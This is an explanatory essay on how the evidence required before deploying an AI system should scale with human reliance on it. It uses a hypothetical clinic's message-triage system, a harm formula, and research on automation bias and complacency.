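# Matching the evidence required of an AI system to how heavily people will rely on it

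## What it means to rely on an AI system, and what counts as evidence

Before an organisation uses an AI system for a given purpose, someone decides how much testing to require, and what kind. That person may work for the developer, a regulator, or the hospital or bank buying the system. The testing they require is the level of evidence for that use. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long known that accidents with automation often depend on how closely people check a machine as well as on how often it fails. It is less settled whether the level of evidence should rise when people check less.

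### A clinic with 100,000 messages

A hypothetical clinic receives 100,000 written messages a year from its patients. An AI system marks each message urgent or not urgent as it arrives, and a nurse then decides how to handle it, for example with a phone call within the hour or a place in the ordinary queue. Real clinics have a growing number of messages to sort. *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care*, a 2024 paper, reports that messages to physicians through online patient portals rose 157% over pre-pandemic levels. It also notes that even where a team shares one inbox, someone has to read each message and judge its urgency. In the hypothetical clinic, 100,000 messages over 250 working days come to 400 a day. A nurse who spent a minute on each would need almost seven hours a day to read them.

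The clinic can use the system in three ways, and one example shows how they differ. Near the end of a long message about a repeat prescription, a man mentions that his left arm has felt heavy since breakfast. The system wrongly marks the message as not urgent.

The system is equally accurate in all three uses, but the chance of catching its mistake differs. In message-first use, the nurse reads every message and forms a view before looking at the verdict. The message mentions the arm, so the system's mistake does harm only if the nurse has begun to skim or abandons a correct judgement on seeing the verdict. In summary-only use, the nurse sees the verdict and a short summary that the same system wrote. If the summary leaves out the arm, nothing on the screen gives the nurse a reason to doubt the verdict. The nurse's check therefore depends on the same processing that produced the mistake.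 In unchecked use, the verdict alone routes the message, and no one looks at it until the man's turn comes.

### Reliance and trust

Reliance means acting on a system's output. An observer can see whether the nurse calls the patient or leaves the message in the queue. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the system will help, and researchers mostly learn about it by asking people. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See placed the two at different points in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. They argued that trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, because other factors intervene. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to switch it on.

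People may also have to rely on a system they distrust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance. Suppose the clinic adopts summary-only use over the nurse's objections. The nurse thinks the summaries are poor but has 400 of them to clear each day and no time to open the originals, so the nurse acts on nearly all of them. A staff survey would show low trust, but the man with the heavy arm would still wait. When deciding how much testing a system needs, people's behaviour matters more than their attitude, so staff scepticism is only weak reassurance.

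The standard vocabulary for reliance that goes wrong comes from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. They defined use as voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, usually because of false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition is, and operators then learn to ignore the alarm. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who work alongside the machine. The clinic that takes the original messages away from an unwilling nurse is probably an example of abuse, since the nurse's reliance is not voluntary.

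False alarms are a severe problem in message triage. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, tested a range of tools on 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Physicians judged that about 8% of the messages described a hazard. One screening tool caught 85.5% of those but raised 729 alerts per 1,000 messages, and fewer than one alert in ten was real. A nurse who sees nine false alarms for every true one has some reason to start ignoring them, though Basu and colleagues did not test whether clinicians would.

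Lee and See's remedy for both misuse and disuse was calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. Overtrust leads to misuse, as in their example of pilots who failed to take manual control while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320. Distrust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See also wanted trust to be specific, so that it follows the system's ability at a particular function and a particular moment. The clinic's system might be excellent on chest pain and poor on side effects of medication. A nurse who trusts it equally on both, even at a level that is right on average, will rely on it too much for messages about side effects and too little for messages about chest pain.

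Over-reliance is acting on wrong output, and the over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that people act on. Under-reliance is rejecting correct output. Appropriate reliance requires people to follow correct output and reject wrong output because they can tell the two apart. If a system is right 95% of the time, a nurse who follows all of its output will also be right 95% of the time but, as Raees and Papangelis observe of such users, is merely complying. The nurse's over-reliance rate is 100%, and the clinic could not learn this from a report that the nurse and the system agree.

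### Complacency and automation bias

Two mechanisms produce most of the over-reliance that researchers describe. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Automation bias is using an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. For example, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the accuracy of radiologists reading mammograms fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong, even though they were looking at the images themselves.

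Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap, with attention central to each. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they do in most clinics. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias causes people to miss problems that the system failed to flag and to follow advice that is wrong. Training and instructions do not prevent it, and working in a team does not remove it. In a more recent trial, physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled when a model gave them bad advice. Sánchez grades the medical evidence as suggestive, since it comes from single studies or weak designs, and nobody yet knows how large or lasting the effects are. Still, the research gives a clinic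 little reason to count on its nurses' experience and a warning as its safeguard.

### What can count as evidence

The easiest evidence to collect is a benchmark score: a developer runs the system on a fixed set of problems and counts how many answers match the key. In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,569 patient messages, in which the model chooses the more urgent of two. Enough of these comparisons will sort a whole inbox. They preferred comparisons to labels because clinicians disagree about what "urgent" means, depending on their specialty, experience and even whether they work in a city or in the country. They knew of no accepted standard outside emergency medicine, so they devised a six-level scale with clinicians. For most of the messages, a language model inferred the level from a clinician's reply. A benchmark like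 this allows quick comparison between models, but it does not settle where the invented clinic should draw its line between urgent and not urgent, and its answer key depends partly on a model's interpretation of what clinicians wrote.

Tests on local cases use the messages that the clinic's own patients send, and the results can be very different from those on scripted cases. Basu and colleagues gave the same models 41 scenarios scripted by physicians and the 2,000 real messages. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 81.5% of the hazards in the scripted set and 29.7% in the real one. GPT-5.5 went from 85.2% to 32.1%. The scripted set contained only 27 hazards, so its percentages are rough, and newer models have since replaced both of these, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance. The real messages were more colloquial and used simpler language. Sánchez describes a similar result for a sepsis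 model already in use in hospitals, which scored 0.63 on outside validation, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Neither kind of test includes the person who will use the system. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Three language models working alone (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all old by now) named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than people who used a search engine or their own knowledge. The transcripts show that people often described their symptoms incompletely, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations. People also left correct suggestions out of their answers. Neither scores on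 medical exam questions nor tests in which another language model played the patient predicted these results.

Those participants were laypeople, and a nurse would presumably do better. But doctors have shown a milder version of the problem. In a randomized trial that Sánchez covers, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Most such trials use written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, published in September 2026, came closer to ordinary work by giving physicians the system's suggestions during a simulated consultation, while they were still gathering information.

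A field trial uses the system in real work and compares the results with ordinary practice. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to mammogram reading with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women against 5.0, with 44% less reading work, and cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common. Few systems are tested this well. Even a field trial can leave reliance unmeasured. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial from January 2026, checked whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments by comparing clinical notes written with and without its help. The notes were almost indistinguishable, which the researchers took as compelling evidence against copying. They are probably right, but notes that are similar on average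 don't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

The last kind of evidence is a written safety argument, which engineers call a safety case. The developer or operator states a claim, such as "this system is safe enough for summary-only use in this clinic", breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches test results to each. The document adds no new data, but it is useful because its author must write down "the nurse will catch most of the mistakes" as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

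Evaluations often leave out how an AI system performs in use, to judge by the National Academies' record of a 2024 workshop, *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025). Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind described a review that found most evaluations examine the model in isolation, and Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research said people tend to measure what is easy to measure. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University added that in fields such as medicine a good prediction does not always lead to a good decision, and he argued for randomized trials that run for years.

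### Capability thresholds and usage thresholds

A rule that requires more evidence needs a trigger, which can be a capability threshold or a usage threshold. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer's policy requires more safeguards or more testing. The safety policies of frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most advanced models, rely heavily on these thresholds. A usage threshold depends on how and where people use the model. If the clinic switches from message-first to summary-only use, the model stays the same, so the switch cannot trigger a capability threshold. It could trigger a usage threshold, such as one that requires new tests once staff leave more than a tenth of the messages unopened. If the developer instead releases a much stronger model and the nurse still reads every message first, the release could trigger a capability threshold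 but not the usage threshold.

The two also differ in who can apply them. A laboratory can measure a model's abilities before release, but it may never learn that a particular nurse has stopped opening messages. The clinic knows that, or could find out, but it usually can't test the model in depth.

### What should set the bar

Should the clinic demand more evidence before it lets the nurse stop reading the messages? One answer is that it should, because evidence ought to follow reliance. The nurse's reading catches some of the system's mistakes, and when the reading stops, the system has to be good enough without it. Basu and colleagues built their study on roughly this principle. For triage without a physician they required a tool to catch at least 80% of hazards and also to clear at least 80% of harmless messages, and nothing they tested came close. Where clinicians would review every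 flagged message, they dropped the requirement about harmless messages, and two configurations passed. (No clinician would see the unflagged messages even then, so reliance on a "not urgent" verdict stays complete.)

Others would consider only the consequence, meaning how bad the result is if the decision is wrong. A missed heart attack is equally bad in all three arrangements, and research on complacency gives some reason to doubt that the nurse will keep reading carefully for long. On this view, the clinic should test the system from the start as though no one will check it. A third position ties the required evidence to the model's capability. Developers can measure what a model can do but cannot foresee every clinic that will adopt it, and some of the harms that a very capable model makes possible would never reach a nurse for review. The hypothetical clinic would then face the same requirements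 however its nurse worked, until the developer released a more capable model.

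## Deciding whether reliance should raise the bar for evidence

People test machines because they are going to depend on them. El Filali and Bedar (2026) start from this idea in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, and they want test results to determine both whether an organisation deploys a system and how much autonomy it grants the system. If dependence is the reason for testing, more dependence seems to be a reason for more testing, and a short calculation shows how much more.

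### The arithmetic of acting on errors

The expected harm from a system in a year is

H = N × e × a × s

where N is the number of outputs, e is the share of them that are wrong, a is the over-reliance rate, and s is the average cost of an error that someone acts on.

Suppose the clinic's system makes a serious error, marking an urgent message as not urgent, on 0.1% of the 100,000 messages it handles each year. That is 100 errors a year, or about two a week. In message-first use, the nurse might act on 5% of them, so five patients a year would wait when they shouldn't. In summary-only use, the nurse might act on 75%, so 75 patients would wait. Both over-reliance rates are invented. The error rate is optimistic, because if 8% of messages describe a hazard, as in the Medicaid messages that Basu and colleagues studied, a system that misses only 100 a year catches almost 99% of the hazards.

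Suppose the clinic will tolerate at most five such patients a year. The maximum error rate it can permit is then *H* / (*N* × *a* × *s*), which falls as *a* rises.

| Over-reliance rate (a) | Errors acted on in a year when e is 0.1% | Error rate that keeps the number to five |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 25% | 25 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 75% | 75 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 100% | 100 | 1 in 20,000 |

A clinic that increases its reliance on an AI system from 5% to 75% needs a system with one-fifteenth the error rate. It also needs to show that the error rate is that low, which takes far more test cases.

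Economists and computer scientists who model the checking of AI output multiply the same two probabilities. In Yin, Su and Li (2026), *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, paid workers review an AI's answers, and the final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the worker fails to notice. The over-reliance rate is the probability that the worker misses an error when the AI makes one. *From Process to Evidence*, a 2026 paper on lawyers' use of AI, treats this rate as something to measure for each tool and task, in terms of how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

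The rate can change quickly with effort. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives a commonly used curve on which the chance of catching an error is 1 − exp(−αt), where t is the effort spent checking and α is the checker's skill. If effort is reading time and a full minute with a message catches 95% of the system's errors, six seconds catches only about 26%. A nurse who cuts reading time to a tenth therefore moves from roughly the top row of the table to the third. The curve is a modelling convenience that nobody has fitted to nurses, but it makes a large jump in the rate plausible.

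The formula multiplies averages, which works only if the factors are unrelated. The nurse may catch the system's obvious mistakes but miss the subtle ones, such as overlooking a heavy arm mentioned at the end of a message about a prescription. If the subtle mistakes are also the dangerous ones, an over-reliance rate averaged over all errors will be too low. The clinic should therefore estimate that rate, *a*, for serious errors only.

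### Should consequence alone set the bar?

Someone could accept the arithmetic and still want the clinic to ignore a. Philosophers of science have long argued that the proof people demand should depend on the stakes. Rudner (1953) wrote in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that how sure we need to be depends on "how serious a mistake would be". Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required, before the first atomic detonation, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Heather Douglas has since developed the argument, and *Gatekeeping* (2026), a partial history of cold fusion, quotes a passage from Douglas that is close to the clinic's problem. An emergency room tries hard not to miss a heart attack and accepts a very high rate of false alarms, although the same error rates might be fine where mistakes are trivial. On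 this view, the bar should depend on s, however rarely the nurse follows the system.

But the fuller quotation in *Inductive Risk* shows that Rudner was writing about mistakes in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The bomb's designers were going to rely on their conclusion completely, so they didn't need to consider the degree of reliance separately. The clinic does, because it can choose how far to act on each verdict. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) accordingly describes risk along two dimensions: the weight a system's output carries against other evidence, and the consequence of a wrong decision. Its account of consequence includes whether someone could detect the error before it did harm.

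The objection is partly right, because the severity of errors can vary far more than the over-reliance rate. The rate cannot exceed 100%, so going from 5% to full over-reliance multiplies the harm by at most 20. Severity has no such limit: a missed heart attack may be thousands of times worse than a late repeat prescription, and some errors could be far worse than that. It therefore makes sense to set the bar as though people will act on every output, and to lower it only if someone shows that the over-reliance rate is low.

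When a single failure would be catastrophic and irreversible, the severity of that failure should determine how much evidence is required, and the discount for checkers should count for very little. A yearly average is the wrong basis for planning against such a failure, and hardly anyone could show that checkers will catch 95% of failures that have never happened.

### Can anyone forecast reliance?

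If the bar for evidence depends on reliance, someone has to estimate reliance before the system is in use, which is hard for general-purpose models. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that what people type into an open-ended language model depends on their own choices, the model's earlier replies, the interface and the surrounding workflow. An evaluator can write down a probability distribution over these inputs, but that gives no reason to think future conversations will follow it. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, call the variety in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and repurpose tools "user entropy", and argue that benchmarks treat it as noise. An error rate by itself doesn't show whether users notice the errors and correct them or copy them into other documents.

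Both papers also offer a partial answer. Mukundan and colleagues accept that a forecast may be defensible if the workflow is bounded, and want regulators to require explicit limits on tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions. The clinic's system has one task, one screen and one kind of user. Schwartz and Waters are building a testing programme in which large panels of people try realistic tasks with commercial systems and describe how they used them, worked around them or gave up on them. Their paper describes a plan, so we don't yet know how well the panels predict behaviour at work.

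The clinic doesn't need an exact forecast. Suppose it can estimate only that, under summary-only use, the nurse will act on between 30% and 90% of serious errors. The permitted error rate then lies between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 18,000, and a system that meets the stricter figure is acceptable across the whole range. If the clinic knows nothing about how often the nurse will act on these errors, the range extends to 100%, and the bar is 1 in 20,000. Mukundan and colleagues recommend a similar test whenever evidence can only narrow a quantity to a range, which is to check whether the proposed action stays justified throughout that range.

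The objection is stronger for the company that trained the underlying model. Millions of people may use the model in ways the company never anticipated, and no single over-reliance rate describes them all. The company can still state which uses its tests support, and leave each clinic to show that its own use is one of them.

### When better evidence changes reliance

The formula's weakest assumption is that e and a are independent. There are several reasons to expect people to check a system less as it improves, and if they do, halving the error rate won't halve the harm.

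In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed a larger share of the items they were looking for as those items became rarer. In one experiment, when targets made up 10% of the items, people missed more than half of them. Pooling more people's judgments made the miss rate worse, because most of them were making the same mistake. These people were labelling items from scratch, not checking an AI, but *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a similar pattern in work with automation, where people detected more failures when reliability was lower. Serious errors at the clinic are a hundred times rarer than the targets in that experiment.

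Checking an AI's answers is also less worthwhile when the AI makes fewer errors. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that a person who is more likely than the AI to be right may still sensibly defer to it, if working out the answer takes more effort than the extra accuracy is worth to that person. Yin and colleagues prove that if an employer pays checkers in proportion to the accuracy of the final answers, the pay needed to keep them alert grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the minimum pay. More sophisticated pay rules based on accuracy slow this growth but can't stop it.

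Over time, people may lose the ability to check the AI's output. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for the share of cases people must work themselves to keep their skill steady: γ / (φπ + γ), where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from failures and γ is how fast skill fades without practice. As π approaches zero, the share approaches 100%. In radiology, where the AI is good, the share is more than nine cases in ten. This result is weaker if people also learn from checking correct output, but it disappears only if they learn as much from a correct output as from a failure.

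A certificate might lower people's guard before any of this happens, but the evidence for this is thin. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports interviews about labels that certify AI systems. The interviewees disagreed about whether a label would make them trust a system, and the study did not measure how they behaved.

The best direct evidence comes from hiring. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, and gave them either no AI or one that was right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time. Recruiters with an AI knew how accurate it was. Those with the 85% AI followed its advice more often than those with the 75% AI, spent less time on each application, and made worse judgments. The difference in judgment was statistically significant when Dell'Acqua scored decisions and the recruiters' confidence together on a ten-point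 scale, but not when decisions were scored only as right or wrong. On average, recruiters with any of the three AIs did better than those with none, and those with the perfect AI did best.

Two economic models give different explanations for how a better AI system could produce a worse result. In Qi and Wang (2026), *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, joint performance improves with the AI as long as people judge its ability correctly. The gain slows if they underestimate the AI and can reverse only if they overestimate it. A clinic whose nurses overestimate the AI could fix the problem by telling them its true error rate. In Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, people know exactly how good the AI is and still slack off, because effort is a burden and they know the AI will often do the job without them. Dell'Acqua's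 recruiters had been told the AI's accuracy and had practised with feedback, so their behaviour fits the second explanation better, and telling people the true accuracy may not be enough to prevent the problem.

This weakens the simple arithmetic, but only to a limited extent, because a can't exceed 100%. If halving e causes a to rise from 40% to 60%, harm still falls by a quarter. Harm increases only if a more than doubles, which is impossible once people already act on more than half of the errors. In summary-only use, where a is 75%, halving the error rate leaves 50 errors. Even if the nurse acts on all of them, that is fewer than the 75 acted on before. In message-first use, harm can rise sharply. If the improvement leads the nurse to stop reading carefully, and a goes from 5% to 75%, the number of patients who wait rises from 5 to about 38.

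The economic models fit this pattern. In the simplest version of Athey and colleagues' model, the organisation and the worker want the same thing. As the AI improves, the organisation's payoff falls until the AI succeeds half the time, then rises, returning to its starting level when the AI is perfect. The loss occurs when people who were doing most of the work hand it over to a mediocre AI.

This feedback is therefore a reason to set the bar according to how much people will rely on the system once they know it has passed. A stricter test may increase reliance again, which would require a still stricter test, but this cycle ends once people rely on the system fully. If the system makes one serious error in 20,000 messages, the clinic stays within its limit of five patients even if the nurse reads none of the messages.

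An employer can also reward checking directly. Yin and colleagues propose planting a small share of outputs that the employer knows to be wrong and paying a bonus for each one a worker corrects. The reward for paying attention then depends on how often the employer plants errors, not on how accurate the AI is. The clinic's nurse encounters about two serious errors in 2,000 messages a week, and planting errors in 1% of messages would add 20. The clinic would have to make the planted errors look real and build them from old, resolved messages so that no patient waited because of a test. Another remedy is to use a system with predictable weaknesses. *When better AI makes oversight harder*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, recommends AI that is reliably good at some tasks and reliably poor at others, because people then know where to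 look for errors.

### Will developers call everything advisory?

If systems that people rely on lightly need less evidence, developers have a reason to describe every product as advice that a human will review. Doing so is easy, and it shifts responsibility for mistakes towards the reviewer. It is unclear how often developers do this. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a manufacturer that chooses how accurate to make an advisory system and a user who decides how much effort to put into the decision. Users who overestimate the system put in less effort, and the manufacturer may then invest too little or too much in accuracy.

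This is an objection to setting the bar by the label. In the formula, *a* describes what people do, which a developer can't change by rewriting the manual. Mukundan and colleagues would make an institution justify the claims conveyed by its interfaces and decision practices, as well as those in its documents. A screen that shows the nurse a verdict and a summary, with the original message three clicks away, conveys that the summary is enough. Mukundan and colleagues also put the burden of proof on the institution that wants to use the output, which fits the idea that a lower bar must be earned. Calling a system "advisory" should lower the bar only after someone has shown that the people receiving the advice regularly reject it when it is wrong. Any law that exempts advisory systems also has to deal with the temptation to use the label just to lower the bar.

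### What strict testing costs

People can't benefit from a good system until they are allowed to use it, so longer testing delays the benefit. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that testing an AI on its own can undervalue it, since safety depends on the chance that the human and the AI fail together. Its example is a researcher who spots 80% of hazards, helped by an AI that spots 70%. If their misses are independent, both miss only 6% of hazards, while the researcher alone misses 20%. Requiring an AI to outperform the human before anyone may use it would block this AI and leave more than three times as many hazards unnoticed.

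The same example supports requiring more evidence as reliance grows. The AI helps only while the researcher keeps looking for hazards too. If the researcher stops and relies on the AI alone, the pair misses 30% of hazards, which is more than the researcher would miss without the AI.

The same reasoning about delay applies in the clinic. If the present routine, with no AI, left 30 urgent patients waiting each year, message-first use would cut that to 5 on the earlier figures, so 25 patients would miss a prompt reply for each year of extra testing. Summary-only use would raise the number waiting to 75, so each year of delay would spare 45 patients a wait. A single standard for both uses would be too slow for the first or too lax for the second. A fuller calculation would include the harm from under-reliance, which better evidence can reduce if it gives the nurse a good reason to take urgent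 flags seriously.

European law already requires regulators to weigh such costs. Under its principle of proportionality, a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to the tests that the EU's AI Act demands of the most advanced general-purpose models. A test is suitable if it is informative enough about the risk, necessary if no lighter test is equally informative, and balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh what it reveals. They suggest starting with cheap tests on which failure is informative. In their cybersecurity example, the first test points the model to the section of code that contains a planted flaw. If the model fails even then, it is unlikely to find flaws unaided, and the regulator can stop testing. If it passes, it goes on to more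 realistic and expensive tests. The clinic could likewise test its system on scripted messages, then on real ones, then with a nurse using it.

Mougan and colleagues concede that nobody yet has a good method for weighing information against burden. When prior estimates of risk are missing, they would use the scale of deployment, including the number of potential users, to guide the choice of test. In the formula, deployment scale is closer to N than to a. That measure would not distinguish a widely used system that everyone double-checks from one that nobody checks.

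### Foreseeable reliance instead of intended reliance

The argument for letting reliance raise the bar is strongest for decisions like the clinic's, which are numerous and similar, do limited harm when wrong, and are made by people who could notice a mistake if they looked. Someone can then estimate a, check the estimate, and save time and money where people do look for mistakes. The consequences of an error should set the bar instead when one error would be catastrophic or when nobody can say how people will use the system. They should also set it when the person in charge has no independent information to check the system against, since that person will then rely on it almost completely, whatever anyone intended.

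Even where the argument holds, the clinic should use the reliance it can foresee rather than the intended reliance described in its purchasing documents, which people write before the nurse has 400 messages to clear. A clinic that plans for a 5% over-reliance rate and gets 75% has fifteen times the harm it agreed to. If it plans for 75% and gets 5%, it does more testing than it needed and may delay a useful system, but it can foresee that loss and limit it by starting with message-first use.

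Ordinary facts, such as staff rotas, often make reliance foreseeable. Suppose the clinic buys the system for message-first use and expects the nurse to spend a minute on each message, but its rota allots only two hours a day to the inbox, which leaves 18 seconds a message. On the curve used earlier, the nurse would act on about 40% of the serious errors, and the permitted error rate would be roughly 1 in 8,000 instead of the 1 in 1,000 in the plan.

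## Predicting how heavily operators will rely

A rota shows how long the nurse has for each message, but not how the nurse will use that time. To predict that, the clinic has to use experiments on other people. In the most useful ones, researchers give people an aid that is usually right, make it err at chosen moments, and measure how often people follow it when it is wrong. The result is an over-reliance rate, or something close to one. Nobody in the experiments below was sorting a clinic's inbox, so the clinic needs to adjust every number somewhat before using it.

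### Missed events and wrong instructions

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty undergraduates in a flight simulation used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned them that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map never did. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

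On average, students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They relied on the aid this much even though they underestimated it, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. A nurse who thinks poorly of the clinic's system may therefore still follow it. The aid still helped overall, since students with it responded correctly to about 89% of events and students without it to about 84%.

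When the clinic's system misses an urgent message, the nurse is in roughly the position of a student whose aid failed to announce an event. When it marks a harmless message as urgent, the mistake resembles a wrong instruction. Missing an urgent message is the dangerous mistake, so 41% looks like the better starting point for a forecast. But the students' aid displayed nothing when it missed an event, whereas the clinic's system labels the message "not urgent". That label may sway the nurse more than a blank screen would, so the rate could be nearer to 65%.

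### Steady reliability, workload and time in use

The students' tracking task needed constant attention, and competing work like this seems to matter a great deal to how well people monitor automation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, put 40 people through four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and the researchers recorded whether they noticed the malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some people and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the alternating one. When monitoring was their only task, people detected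 failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or not.

Consistent performance made people less watchful here. The clinic's system will probably perform much the same from day to day, so the nurse's situation resembles the constant condition. Deliberately making the system worse at times to keep the nurse alert could endanger patients, but the planted errors that Yin and colleagues propose might have a similar effect safely. Workload is easier to change. A nurse who spends an hour only reading messages is better placed to catch mistakes than one who reads them between phone calls.

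The 20 minutes matter for anyone who hopes to forecast reliance by watching a demonstration. In the first ten minutes with a new tool, people may still be checking everything, and a purchasing committee that sees only those minutes will forecast too little reliance. The clinic would do better to watch a nurse late in a normal shift. (What happens over months is a separate matter.)

Errors are also far more common in the laboratory studies than at the clinic. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100, and the medical trials described below planted errors in half the cases, while the clinic's system makes a serious error once in 1,000 messages. People tend to miss more of what they rarely see, as the labelling experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* found, so the rates at which people missed errors in the laboratory may well be too low for the clinic.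 But undergraduates working for course credit have much less reason to be careful than a nurse with real patients, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

### How much of the decision the system takes over

Reliance also depends on how much of the job the system does. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments compared systems at different levels of automation, from gathering information, through analysing it and choosing an action, to carrying the action out. It used rank correlations because few of the original papers reported effect sizes. A correlation of +1 means that performance improved with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it worsened each time. The average correlation was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand.

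The pattern was strongest where the automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that made this comparison, the averages were +0.68 and −0.90, but the second is based on only the two experiments that measured performance after a breakdown. These are also rank correlations, which show the direction of an effect but not its size.

The clinic's verdict crosses that boundary, because "not urgent" gives the message a place in the queue. If the system only highlighted the sentence about the heavy arm and left the decision to the nurse, it would just be analysing information, and the nurse might well stay more attentive. The analogy is limited because people in these experiments knew something was wrong when the automation stopped and they had to take over, while the clinic's system gives no sign when it fails. The meta-analysis provides less evidence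 about unnoticed errors, which it grouped with other signs that people had lost track of the situation. For that group, the average was −0.29, and six of the eleven experiments found no effect or the opposite effect.

The meta-analysis also found no sign that the number of concurrent tasks made a difference. This fits poorly with the results of Parasuraman and colleagues, but the comparison is weak because only four of the 18 experiments used a single task.

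Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss these 18 experiments, question whether it is practical to predict from experimental data how people will perform in any reasonably complex system, because the behaviour of such systems is emergent and essentially unpredictable. An inbox with one nurse is much simpler than a cockpit or a control room, so the clinic can probably make a rough forecast. A hospital that sends the same verdict to several departments, each with its own habits, should be less confident.

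### Experience and training

Experience partly protects operators against wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez reports that in the mammography experiment mentioned earlier, 27 radiologists read images with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among the moderately experienced, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced, who still got more than half of these images wrong.

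Research on detecting collapsed lungs suggests that the people who gain most from an AI are also the most exposed to its errors. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites one study in which the most junior readers improved most with AI help, and the mammography experiment, in which the least experienced were the most easily misled. In its own data, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases when they had the AI, so they must have been missing many of those cases without it. A specialist who can't find a faint sign unaided has little basis for rejecting a wrong verdict, so experience may protect least in the cases where the clinic needs it most. Experience also doesn't always help, since some research on pilots has found that the more experienced ones were more prone to miss problems that the automation didn't flag.

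*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* links complacency to competition for attention, which helps to explain why experience and training do so little. An experienced nurse knows that a heavy left arm can mean a heart attack, but this knowledge helps only if the nurse reads to the end of the message. Training adds more such knowledge but doesn't reduce the other work competing for the nurse's attention.

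A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether doctors trained to use language models would still follow incorrect recommendations. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three cases.

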